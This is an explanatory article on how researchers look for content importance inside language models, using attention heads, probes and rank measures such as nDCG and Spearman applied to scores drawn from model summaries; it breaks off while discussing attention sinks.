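# Finding where language models represent the importance of content: attention heads, hidden layers and the limits of reading them

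## What is being looked for, and how a match is measured

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to summarise reports, answer questions about long documents and reason through problems in writing. These tasks all involve selecting what is important. A thirty-word summary of a news story leaves out most of the story, so the model must have given a few facts more weight than the others. Older summarising programs often gave each sentence an explicit score that anyone could inspect. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters to an LLM?* that language models do not provide such scores. Several research groups have therefore looked for the weighting inside the network. They compare numbers that the network produces as it reads with an outside measure of importance to see how well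 the two agree.

### What counts as important

The outside measure is hard to define because importance has no single ground truth. Suppose a short news item reports that a ferry ran aground near Bergen on Tuesday, that all 212 passengers got off safely, and that the captain had worked the route since 1998. Somebody summarising it would keep the grounding and drop the captain's career, but a reader who wants to know how experienced the captain was needs only the part about 1998. Content importance, or salience, always depends on the task, and researchers can put a number on it only after they have fixed a procedure for measuring it.

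Researchers can ask a model for summaries of several lengths and count how often each of the document's words appears in them. The counts give an importance distribution, a set of scores over the document's words that sums to one. Researchers can also ask annotators to mark the sentences that contain the answer to a question, or delete a word or sentence and measure how much the model's output changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of this deletion test, in which a word's importance is the probability the model gives to its answer with the word present, minus the probability without it. Researchers can also record readers' eye movements and treat the words on which the eyes rest longest as the important ones.

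Summary counts and deletion tests describe the model, while annotations and gaze describe people, so they need not agree. Deleting part of a text can also leave it unlike ordinary writing, so part of the shift that follows may come from the oddness of the input. Human ratings are limited by disagreement between people. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 18 experts rate how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between raters averaged 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for abstracts of clinical trials, but only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. The researchers decline to treat the ratings as a gold standard, partly because what people call important may differ from what they would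 put in a summary. A poor match between a network and human ratings can thus mean that the network ranks content differently from people, or that the raters agreed too little for anything to match them well.

Before about 2018, summarising programs relied mostly on surface clues. Hans Peter Luhn proposed counting words in 1958, on the idea that writers repeat words related to their subject. Another method took the opening sentences, because news articles put the main facts first. Zhou and colleagues note that this crude rule stayed among the hardest to beat for years. TextRank, which Rada Mihalcea and Paul Tarau introduced in 2004, turns a text into a graph by linking words that occur near each other, then gives high scores to words linked to other high-scoring words. These methods are still used as baselines. If a reading of a network's internals matches importance no better than TextRank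 does, it adds little to what the text alone already shows.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector $h_\ell$ of a token after layer $\ell$ is

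$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, while attention carries information from one token to another (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a document of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers, none of them labelled.

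Attention runs in many parallel units, the attention heads. Even Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 512 of them. For every token, a head computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of token $j$ to get a matching score, and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. A function called softmax then turns the matching scores into positive shares that sum to one:

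$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i.$$

The share $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. For example, if three tokens have scaled matching scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions, applies one more multiplication, and adds the result to the hidden state of token $i$.

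The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token has access to the whole input. The hidden state of a name in the first line of an article therefore cannot reflect that the name appears ten more times later. Prompt order matters for the same reason. An instruction to summarise can affect the hidden states of the document's words only if it comes before the document.

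### Two routes into the network

One method uses attention weights and requires no training. For a single head, researchers add up the weights that each token receives from all other positions, a sum called the attention received. They rank the words by this sum and compare the ranking with the importance scores. A match identifies a specific head in a specific layer, which researchers can then switch off.

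The mask biases the sum toward early tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens in a text of 100 tokens. The second token gives half its attention to the first, the third gives a third, and so on. The first token receives a total of about 4.2 from later tokens, and the last receives nothing. News stories put their main facts at the top, so a head whose attention doesn't depend on content could still agree somewhat with importance scores for news.

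*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts an older dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. The same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing high-attention words often changed little, while removing low-attention words sometimes did great damage. Part of the reason is that an attention weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a tiny vector has almost no effect. The dispute led to a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Attention is plausible as an explanation if it falls on the words a reader would underline, and faithful only if the model's output depends on those words in the way the weights suggest.

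The other route trains a probe, a small model that takes a token's hidden state and predicts its importance score while the network itself stays unchanged. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state plus a constant. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some documents and test them on others. They usually repeat this at every layer, which shows at what depth the score is easiest to recover. A probe can combine faint signals from thousands of entries, signals that no single head displays.

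The drawback is that the probe is also trained. Barez and colleagues warn that it can learn something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech, and that a flexible enough probe can fit noise. They advise keeping probes simple and testing them on tasks where they should fail. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed such a test, in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's success comes more from its own capacity than from the network.

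### Measuring the match

Either route ends with two rankings of the same words, and the researcher needs a number for how close they are. Spearman correlation compares the complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings, and there are $n$ items without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for the same order, −1 for the exact reverse and about 0 for unrelated orders. A swap at the bottom of the list changes it as much as a swap at the top, which is a drawback for summaries, where the order of the least important words hardly matters.

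The other common measure, nDCG@k, comes from web search and counts only the first $k$ places. The letters stand for normalised discounted cumulative gain. One goes down the ranking, takes the true score $y_r$ of the item in place $r$, divides it by a discount that grows with $r$, and adds up:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{y_r}{\log_2(r+1)}.$$

nDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect top $k$ scores 1. Some versions replace $y_r$ with $2^{y_r}-1$, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

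Suppose four words have true scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and $k$ is 3. The scores in the first three places are divided by 1, 1.585 and 2. The best order gives 1.0 + 0.505 + 0.1 = 1.605. A ranking that starts with the words worth 0.8, 1.0 and 0.1 gives 0.8 + 0.631 + 0.05 = 1.481. The ratio, 1.481 / 1.605, is about 0.92.

| True scores, in the order the ranking puts them | DCG@3 | nDCG@3 | Spearman |
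|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.605 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.481 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| Average over all random orders | 1.119 | 0.70 | 0.0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.626 | 0.39 | −1.0 |

The bottom row is the worst possible ranking, exactly backwards, and it still scores 0.39. A random ordering of the words scores 0.70 on average. A middling nDCG can therefore come from a ranking that is no better than random, or worse.

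To correct nDCG for chance, we first calculate the score expected from a random order. In a random order, each place holds, on average, the mean of all the true scores, so we compute nDCG with that mean in every place. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rank genes, subtracts this random value from the nDCG, divides the result by one minus the random value, and sets anything below zero to zero. With this correction, the 0.92 above becomes about 0.75. *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) argued for a similar correction in search.

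The nDCG@10 of a random ranking depends heavily on the document. In a text of 100 words where ten score 1.0 and the rest 0.1, a random ranking gets 0.19 on average. In a text of 20 words where ten score 1.0 and the rest 0.5, it gets 0.75. A head that reaches 0.7 on short chat messages and 0.5 on long articles may therefore well be doing better on the articles, relative to chance.

*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) shows an extreme form of the problem. With the usual logarithmic discount and no cut-off at $k$, nDCG tends to 1 for every ranking method, good or bad, as the list grows. The paper also proves that, once the list is long enough, the better of two substantially different methods almost always gets the higher nDCG. So nDCG is a sound way to compare two heads on the same documents, but a high score is weak evidence that a head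 is close to the truth.

Zhou and colleagues tried several measures and chose Spearman for the whole ranking and nDCG@10 for the top. One of their criteria was how much of its possible range a measure covers in practice, which nDCG@10 met perfectly. But a measure can cover its whole range and still give random orders a high average, so its scores still need to be compared with chance.

### Predictable, computed, used

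If the match is good and well above chance, importance is *predictable* from the network's internal states. To establish this, a researcher needs to test on documents that were not used to fit the probe or choose the head, and to compare the results with TextRank, the opening sentences and a random order. Predictability may be enough for some purposes, such as highlighting passages for a reader.

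Showing that the network *computes* importance takes more than a successful probe. A hidden state carries information about which word it belongs to and roughly where that word stands in the document. From that alone, a probe could learn that names near the top tend to matter and that "of" does not, in which case the probe would be computing importance rather than the network. The usual check is the random-weights control, which trains the same probe on a copy of the network with randomised weights. If the probe predicts importance clearly better from the trained network, then training put something useful into the hidden states. That something may not be importance, since a trained network also marks names and topics more clearly than a random one. Better evidence would come from comparing the probe's scores for the same word in two documents, one where it is central and one where it is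 incidental, or from finding the components that write the score into the hidden state.

Whether the network *uses* the score is a question about cause and effect, and only intervention can settle it. Ablation removes a component and measures what changes in the output. For a head, researchers replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, which is less likely to push the network into a state that never occurs in normal running. For a probe they can subtract from each hidden state the part that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

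$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If subtracting the information changes what the summaries include, that information probably mattered, although the subtraction may have removed other information too. Researchers can also copy internal states from one text into the processing of another, a method called activation patching, to see whether the output changes to match the first text.

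A null result is harder to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Later layers also sometimes compensate for a missing part, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair. When Paul Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time in 2019, most removals made little difference, but this does not show that most of the heads are unused.

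A probe can recover information from a model's hidden layers even when that information does not decide the model's output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had given a wrong one, against about 2% by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover relations between concepts in all four models tested, but that in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing the directions the probes had found often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements. Ablating the internal features that lined up best with the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as ablating features chosen by a method that took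 into account how active they were.

A layer can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet patching the parts of the image that showed the objects flipped the answer. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. A search that keeps only the heads and layers with the best match can therefore miss places where the selection happens.

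## Importance scores taken from a model's own summaries

Searching inside a network for where it represents importance requires importance scores as a target, and the model's own summaries can supply them. When the limit for a summary falls from 200 words to 10, the model must drop most of the content, and whatever remains presumably matters most. Two studies used this idea, one to score the questions that a summary answers and the other to score single words.

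### Which questions a short summary still answers

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The texts were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Summaries of such texts are rare in training data, so the models had few examples to imitate.

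The researchers divided content into questions that most documents of one kind answer, such as what the main intervention in a trial was. Linguists call these "questions under discussion". GPT-4o wrote the questions after reading sample summaries, and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 21 questions for the trials and 10 for the meetings. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. A third model checked which claims each summary entails, meaning that the claim must be true if the summary is. The question's score for that summary is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of claims in the full answer and $k$ is the number that the summary entails. For example, if the answer about the intervention has four claims, for the drug, the dose, the placebo and the duration, a 20-word summary that mentions only the drug scores 0.25. The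 researchers averaged these scores over all documents to find the length at which summaries stop answering a question.

Even 10-word summaries of the trial abstracts usually included the focus of the study and the condition treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How common a topic was across abstracts did not determine how readily summaries included it. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

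### How stable the scores are

Each model summarised every document five times at each length. The question scores from different runs correlated at 0.98 on average. This does not prove that the models have firm priorities, because scores from random extracts of the documents correlated at 0.92. Each score is an average over 90 to 200 documents, and averaging removes most chance variation however the content was chosen. The figures also come from 200-word summaries, and a typical trial abstract has only 290 words, so there was little to leave out.

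A stricter comparison is whether two runs of the same model include the same individual claims. Trienes and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was about 0.80 for the trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other texts. These values are better evidence that a model makes much the same choices each time than the 0.98 is.

### Summaries compared with ratings

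The researchers also tried the simpler method of asking each model to rate the importance of the questions from 1 to 5, five times in shuffled order. Repeated ratings by the same model correlated at 0.45 on average, from 0.20 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.76 for GPT-4o. The ratings correlated with the same model's summaries at only 0.33 on average, and at most 0.56. A search for whatever drives the summaries should therefore start from the summaries rather than the ratings.

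Ratings can also be too uniform to be useful. In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (2026), people and models labelled the important sentences of short stories. The perplexity of the labels, roughly the effective number of different answers, averaged 2.03 for people but 1.18 for GPT-4.1.

The 18 experts rated the same questions as the models, under almost the same instructions. Three physicians rated the trials, and five researchers or graduate students rated each of the other kinds of text. The models' summaries correlated with these ratings at 0.24 on average. How poor this result is depends on how much the experts agreed with each other. If they share one underlying ranking and differ only by random error, even a perfect copy of that ranking would correlate with a single expert's ratings at about the square root of the agreement between experts. The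 table gives this rough ceiling next to the results for the models that the study lists individually.

| Texts | Agreement between experts | Rough ceiling | Model summaries and experts | Random extracts and experts | GPT-4o's ratings and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Trial abstracts | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
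| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The average is 0.24, but results varied widely between kinds of text. On meetings, the summaries followed the experts' priorities fairly well. On astrophysics papers, the experts agreed so little that no score could have matched them much better. The real mismatch was on trial abstracts, where the physicians agreed moderately but the models' summaries matched them no better than random extracts did. These results are uncertain because each kind of text had only 10 to 21 questions, and two unrelated rankings of ten items correlate above 0.56 about one time in twenty.

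The physicians' priorities differed from those in the models' summaries on two questions about the trials. All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating of 5, while the score from the models' summaries, rescaled to the same range, was 2.5. The study's recommendations scored 2.0 with the physicians and 4.6 in the summaries. One physician commented that readers should draw such conclusions themselves.

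GPT-4o's ratings, on the other hand, matched the experts better than the experts matched each other on all four kinds of text. But model scores tend to match human scores collected the same way, so this doesn't make ratings the better measure of importance in general. *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) scored each person, place or thing in a document by how many of five human-written summaries mention it. Counting mentions in five model-written summaries reproduced these scores with a correlation of 0.54, while asking GPT-4o for scores directly reached only 0.25. Part of the advantage came from a matching step trained on hand-checked examples, but the summary method still reached 0.38 with a ready-made matching program.

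### Counting words across ten summaries

An attention head distributes its weight over tokens, so nobody can compare it directly with a score for a question about a whole genre. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored words. They asked each model to summarise a document in exactly 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 100, which gives ten summaries $s_1$ to $s_{10}$. The score of word $u_j$ in document $D$ for model $M$ is the share of summaries that contain it:

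$$\hat{I}_M(D)_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[u_j \in s_i].$$

The bracket is 1 if the word is in the summary and 0 if not. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the importance distribution.

Take the ferry that ran aground near Bergen, and suppose a model has written ten summaries of the story. For eight of its words the counts might look like this:

| Word | Summaries containing it | Score | Share of the total |
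|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Bergen | 9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| the | 9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| passengers | 8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| aground | 6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 212 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| captain | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1998 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The order is mostly sensible, but "The" ties with "Bergen", and "aground" ranks below "passengers" even though the story is about the accident. The other four summaries may have said that the ferry "hit rocks" instead.

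Zeldes and Lin (2025) argue in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* that one summary may mention something trivial or miss something central, but several summaries are unlikely to repeat the same mistake. They also note that the score doesn't depend on how the document itself is worded, so researchers can test which features of the text go with importance without circular reasoning. The same advantage applies to a search inside the network, because the target scores come from the model's output and are not guaranteed to match any attention head.

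Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 3,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection, 819 messenger-style English chats from SAMSum and 100 French call-centre dialogues from DECODA. Seven models summarised each text at ten lengths, producing 274,330 summaries. Two models came from Meta's Llama family and four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and these six had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The seventh came from DeepSeek.

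About half of all scored words got 0.1, the lowest score above zero, and only 6–8% got 0.8 or more. Most of the highest-scoring words are names, such as "palestinian" and "washington" in the news articles and the speakers' names, such as "amanda" and "eric", in the chats. Central nouns in the news articles, such as "court" and "dog", also score high. Supporting details get intermediate scores.

Names may do so well partly because summaries agree more on who is in a story than on what happened. Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, had annotators mark which clauses of 32 English documents appear in each of five summaries. About 90% of the clauses appeared in none, and among the rest the largest group appeared in only one. In earlier counts of people and things, most also appeared in no summary, but the next largest group appeared in all five. A name also has few synonyms,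 so a word count will usually find it. A high score is therefore a more reliable sign of who or what a text is about than of the events in it.

The models differ in how widely they spread the scores. On news, DeepSeek's distribution had an entropy of 6.52 bits, as if about 92 words shared the importance equally. For the smallest Qwen model it was 7.28 bits, or about 155 words.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the average position of the important words in a document, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, weighted by score. All the models leaned moderately towards the start, most strongly on news, though much less than a baseline that counts only the first 100 words (0.23 on news). *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023) had found the same lean in six earlier models on ten collections. Word pairs in the model summaries came from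 the first fifth of the text much more often than those in human summaries. The bias can go the other way on novels. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared model summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia and found that the models gave more space to the endings. A lean towards the start matters when searching inside the network, because the causal mask also skews received attention towards the start.

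### Do related models choose alike?

Both studies found that language models select broadly similar content. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between two models as one minus the Spearman correlation of their word scores, and plotted the distances on a two-dimensional map. The seven models lie close together on the map, away from TextRank and plain word counts. Some of that gap is due to the method, because model summaries contain words that are not in the document, which TextRank and word counts cannot score.

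The studies' results differ on whether models from the same family are more alike. On the map, Llama models lie near other Llama models and Qwen models near other Qwen models, more clearly for news than for chats, and size matters less. Trienes and colleagues compared which claims the models' summaries include and found no family effect that was consistent across families and texts. Models from the same family agreed more only in a few cases, such as the Llama 3.1 models on trial abstracts. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini, so size and age did seem to matter in this comparison.

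The unit of comparison could explain the conflict. If one model writes that the ferry "ran aground" and another that it "hit rocks", their word scores differ, but a check of claims may count both as reporting the accident. Models from one family share much of their training and probably many habits of phrasing, and a word count counts these habits as shared priorities. If only one model uses a word, the other scores zero for it, so shared vocabulary also raises the Spearman correlation.

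The data differ too. CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum are old, public datasets with human-written summaries, and Ravaut and colleagues note that popular training sets for instruction-following include both. Two models of one family may therefore have learned from the same reference summaries, which is much less likely for astrophysics discussions. The four Qwen models are also more closely related, since they belong to one generation, while the Llama models that Trienes and colleagues tested range from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

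The unit seems the most likely of these explanations, because it would produce a family effect in words even between models that select identical facts. Scoring one set of summaries both ways would settle the question. Until then, the family clusters are evidence about how models word their summaries, and only weaker evidence about what they treat as important.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) also found similarities across developers. The study applied the shrinking word limit to answers instead of summaries. It asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, about 28 contested topics and recorded which arguments remained at 50 words. All eight gave more weight to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments. Model families can share such a lean and still differ in the details.

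### Weaknesses of the word scores

The most serious weakness is exact matching. A word in the document gets credit only if the same word appears in a summary, and good summaries rephrase. Lin and Zeldes tested string matching on mentions of people and things. 98% of its matches were correct, but it found only 39% of the mentions that human checkers had found, even though the summary writers had been told to stay close to the document's wording. The loss is worse for novels. Hicke and colleagues linked summary sentences to chapters by their shared vocabulary, and this method scored 22 out of 100 on F1, which combines missed and false links. Language models scored between 70 and 88 on the same task.

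A score of zero can mean that the model ignored a word or that it used a synonym. Depending on the model, 54% to 65% of the words in the news articles score zero because they appear in none of the ten summaries. In the chats, the share ranges from 22% for the smallest Llama model to 52% for Qwen2.5-7B. The small Llama model may simply copy more of each chat, and it probably doesn't treat more of it as important.

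The distribution of scores also shows how much rewording goes on between summaries. Suppose a model kept exactly to the length limits, never repeated a word, and wrote each longer summary by adding ten words to the previous one. The first ten words would then score 1.0, the next ten 0.9, and so on down to 0.1, with a tenth of the words at each level. The actual scores are much lower. Half of the words score 0.1, five times as many as in the ideal case, and only 6–8% score 0.8 or more, compared with 30%. Much of the lower half of the ranking must therefore consist of words that appeared in one summary and were replaced in the next. With only one summary per length, which words these are is largely due to chance.

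Function words cause the opposite problem, since some may score high without being important. English prepositions and articles mostly score low, but "in" is among the top words for news, and in the French dialogues "le", "un", "pour" and "de" all reach 0.9 or more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these words matter more in French grammar. A simpler explanation is that it's hard to write even ten words of French without "de", so it would score high for almost any document. One could correct for this by comparing each word's score with its usual score in summaries of other texts, or by leaving function words out. The researchers say that the handling of function words could be refined.

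Models also miss the requested length. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own summaries but don't say how often it happens. In tests by Trienes and colleagues, all the models tended to write too little, though the newer ones did so less, and OLMo could not follow length instructions at all. Suppose a model answers every request for 60 to 100 words with about 60 words. Half of the ten summaries then have nearly the same length, and the score can't distinguish content the model would add at 70 words from content it would add at 100.

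The counts also don't account for context. A word that occurs six times in an article gets one score for all six places, though only one of them may contain the fact used in the summary. A summary that mentions a claim only to reject it raises the scores of the claim's words as much as one that affirms it. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan avoid this second problem by recording separately whether an answer asserts an argument or dismisses it.

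Paraphrase and missed length targets mostly add noise, which would make a real match with the network look weaker than it is. Function words and names can make a match look stronger, since a head that only attends to names would agree with the scores quite well. The top of the ranking is the most trustworthy part, because a word that appears in eight of ten summaries is unlikely to be there by chance. But few words score that high. A news article in this data has about 300 different words, of which 105 to 140 appear in at least one summary and about seven to ten would score 0.8 or more. In a chat, only about three or four would, so nDCG@10 also includes lower-ranked words, whose scores depend more on wording and chance.

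## Attention heads that match summary importance

Zhou and colleagues compared their word importance scores with the attention of every head in the open models they studied. In the heads that matched best, important words received the most attention much more often than expected by chance. But these heads may be responding to simpler features that correlate with importance, such as an early position, frequent repetition or being a name.

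### Scoring every head

The researchers gave each model an instruction to summarise, followed by the document, and recorded the attention weights only while the model read this prompt, before it wrote any of the summary. The weights therefore show how tokens in the prompt attend to each other, but not whether a head copies a name from the document into the summary.

For each head, the researchers summed the attention that each token received and averaged these sums over the tokens in each word. They then scaled these averages to sum to one and compared the resulting ranking of words with the importance distribution, using nDCG@10 and Spearman correlation. They did this for 300 of the news articles, all 819 SAMSum chats and the 100 French dialogues.

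The study describes one head in detail, head 14 in layer 13 of the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Of the model's 512 heads, this one best matches the importance scores for the chats. Its nDCG@10 averages 0.769 and its Spearman correlation 0.352, so it matches the top of the ranking much better than the full order. The study also gives the head's precision, the share of its top words that are important, and its recall, the share of all important words that are among its top words. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, shows what the recall would be if all the head's top words were important.

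| Words taken from the top | Precision | Recall | Highest possible recall (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.150 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.794 | 0.222 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.53 |

Recall is low mainly because each list has only ten words, while the figures imply that 16 to 19 words per chat count as important. Zhou and colleagues instead take the low recall as a sign that the head has a specialised focus.

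Precision is more informative. A chat has about 82 different words, so roughly 22% of a random selection would be important, compared with 68% of the head's top ten. The top-ranked word is almost always important, and words ranked six to ten are important about 57% of the time.

Heads that match summary importance well are mostly in the middle-to-late layers. The Spearman correlation reaches about 0.4 and is highest in the middle layers for Llama models and in the final layers for Qwen2.5 models. This is only a tendency, since one Llama model matches best at layer 13 of 16, which is rather late.

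### What a score of 0.77 is worth

On the chats, 505 of the 512 heads have an nDCG@10 of at least 0.5. TextRank, which uses only the text, also passes that threshold, reaching 0.536 against the same model's importance scores. Its true level may be higher, since it cannot score summary words that are missing from the chat. On news, TextRank has an nDCG@10 of 0.446 even though its Spearman correlation with the importance scores is slightly negative (−0.133), so a middling nDCG is weak evidence that a head matches those scores.

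A random order would score lower still, averaging very roughly 0.3 based on the typical number of words in a chat and the spread of their scores. Nearly every head therefore beats chance. But heads do very different things, so it is unlikely that 505 of 512 track what matters in a conversation. They are more likely to share something simpler, such as the causal mask, which applies to all of them. The early layers also suggest this, because they show some alignment by nDCG@10 but almost none by Spearman correlation.

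The best head outperforms TextRank, scoring 0.769 against 0.536 on nDCG@10 and 0.352 against 0.130 on Spearman correlation. It was chosen as the best of 512 heads on the same chats used to score it, but luck can explain very little of its lead. Its nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of 0.114 between chats, so its average over 819 chats has a standard error of about 0.004. If all 512 heads were equally good, the highest average would be only about 0.012 too high by chance.

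The larger problem is that a search through 512 rankings will find any head whose fixed attention pattern happens to suit the material. In SAMSum, each message starts with the speaker's name, and speakers' names are among the highest-scoring words. A head that attends to names, or to the beginnings of lines, would get the first place right in nearly every chat without tracking what the chat is about. Most chats have only a few speakers, though, so names probably don't explain the good results in places six to ten.

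The match is weak on news articles. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the articles are longer and their summaries reword more. Part of the difference between articles and chats comes from the measure, because a random order would average only about 0.15 on the articles, half as much as on the chats. A fair comparison would correct both results for chance.

### Early tokens collect more attention

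A text of five tokens shows how strongly the causal mask tilts summed attention towards the start. If a head divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, the weights are:

| Attention from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| Token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | | |
| Token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
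| Token 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Sum** | **2.28** | **1.28** | **0.78** | **0.45** | **0.20** |

The first token gets more than eleven times as much as the last, although the head's weights don't depend on content. These sums include the weight each token gives itself. Without that weight, the sums are 1.28, 0.78, 0.45, 0.20 and 0, so the ranking doesn't change.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, proved that the slope does not depend on attention being exactly equal. They assume that the entries of the queries and keys are independent random numbers with the same mean and variance. Every token that a given position can see then has the same expected weight. If $S_j$ is the sum for token $j$, including its weight on itself, then

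$$E(S_{j+1}) - E(S_j) = -E(a_{j,j}) < 0.$$

On average, two neighbouring tokens receive equal attention from every position after the earlier one, but the earlier one also receives attention from itself. The first two sums in the table therefore differ by exactly 1.00, the weight the first token gives itself. Real queries and keys are not random, so a head can overcome the slope, but only if it is quite selective.

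The instruction comes first in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, so the steepest part of the slope falls on it. This doesn't remove the bias, because nDCG and Spearman correlation depend on how the words rank by their sums, not on how far apart those sums are.

One of the study's baselines shows how well position alone might predict importance. It counts words in the first 10 words of a text, the first 20 and so on up to 100, so it favors early words much as summed attention does. When the researchers used nDCG@10 instead of Spearman correlation, the gap between the language models and the simple baselines widened, except for this baseline. They did not compare the attention heads with it.

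Position is unlikely to explain the whole match, however. Importance is skewed most towards the start in news and spread most evenly in the chats, yet the heads match importance better in the chats. The higher chance level on chats explains some of this difference, but a head that only favoured early words should have done comparatively well on news.

### Attention sinks

Much of the attention in large models goes to a token that carries no information about the text. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. The most common one is the special token that marks the start of the input. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that this token receives almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. Its average attention weight was at least 0.8 in 46% of the heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and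 78% in the 405B model.

Attention sinks exist because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. It can instead attend to a token with a tiny value vector, which adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector.

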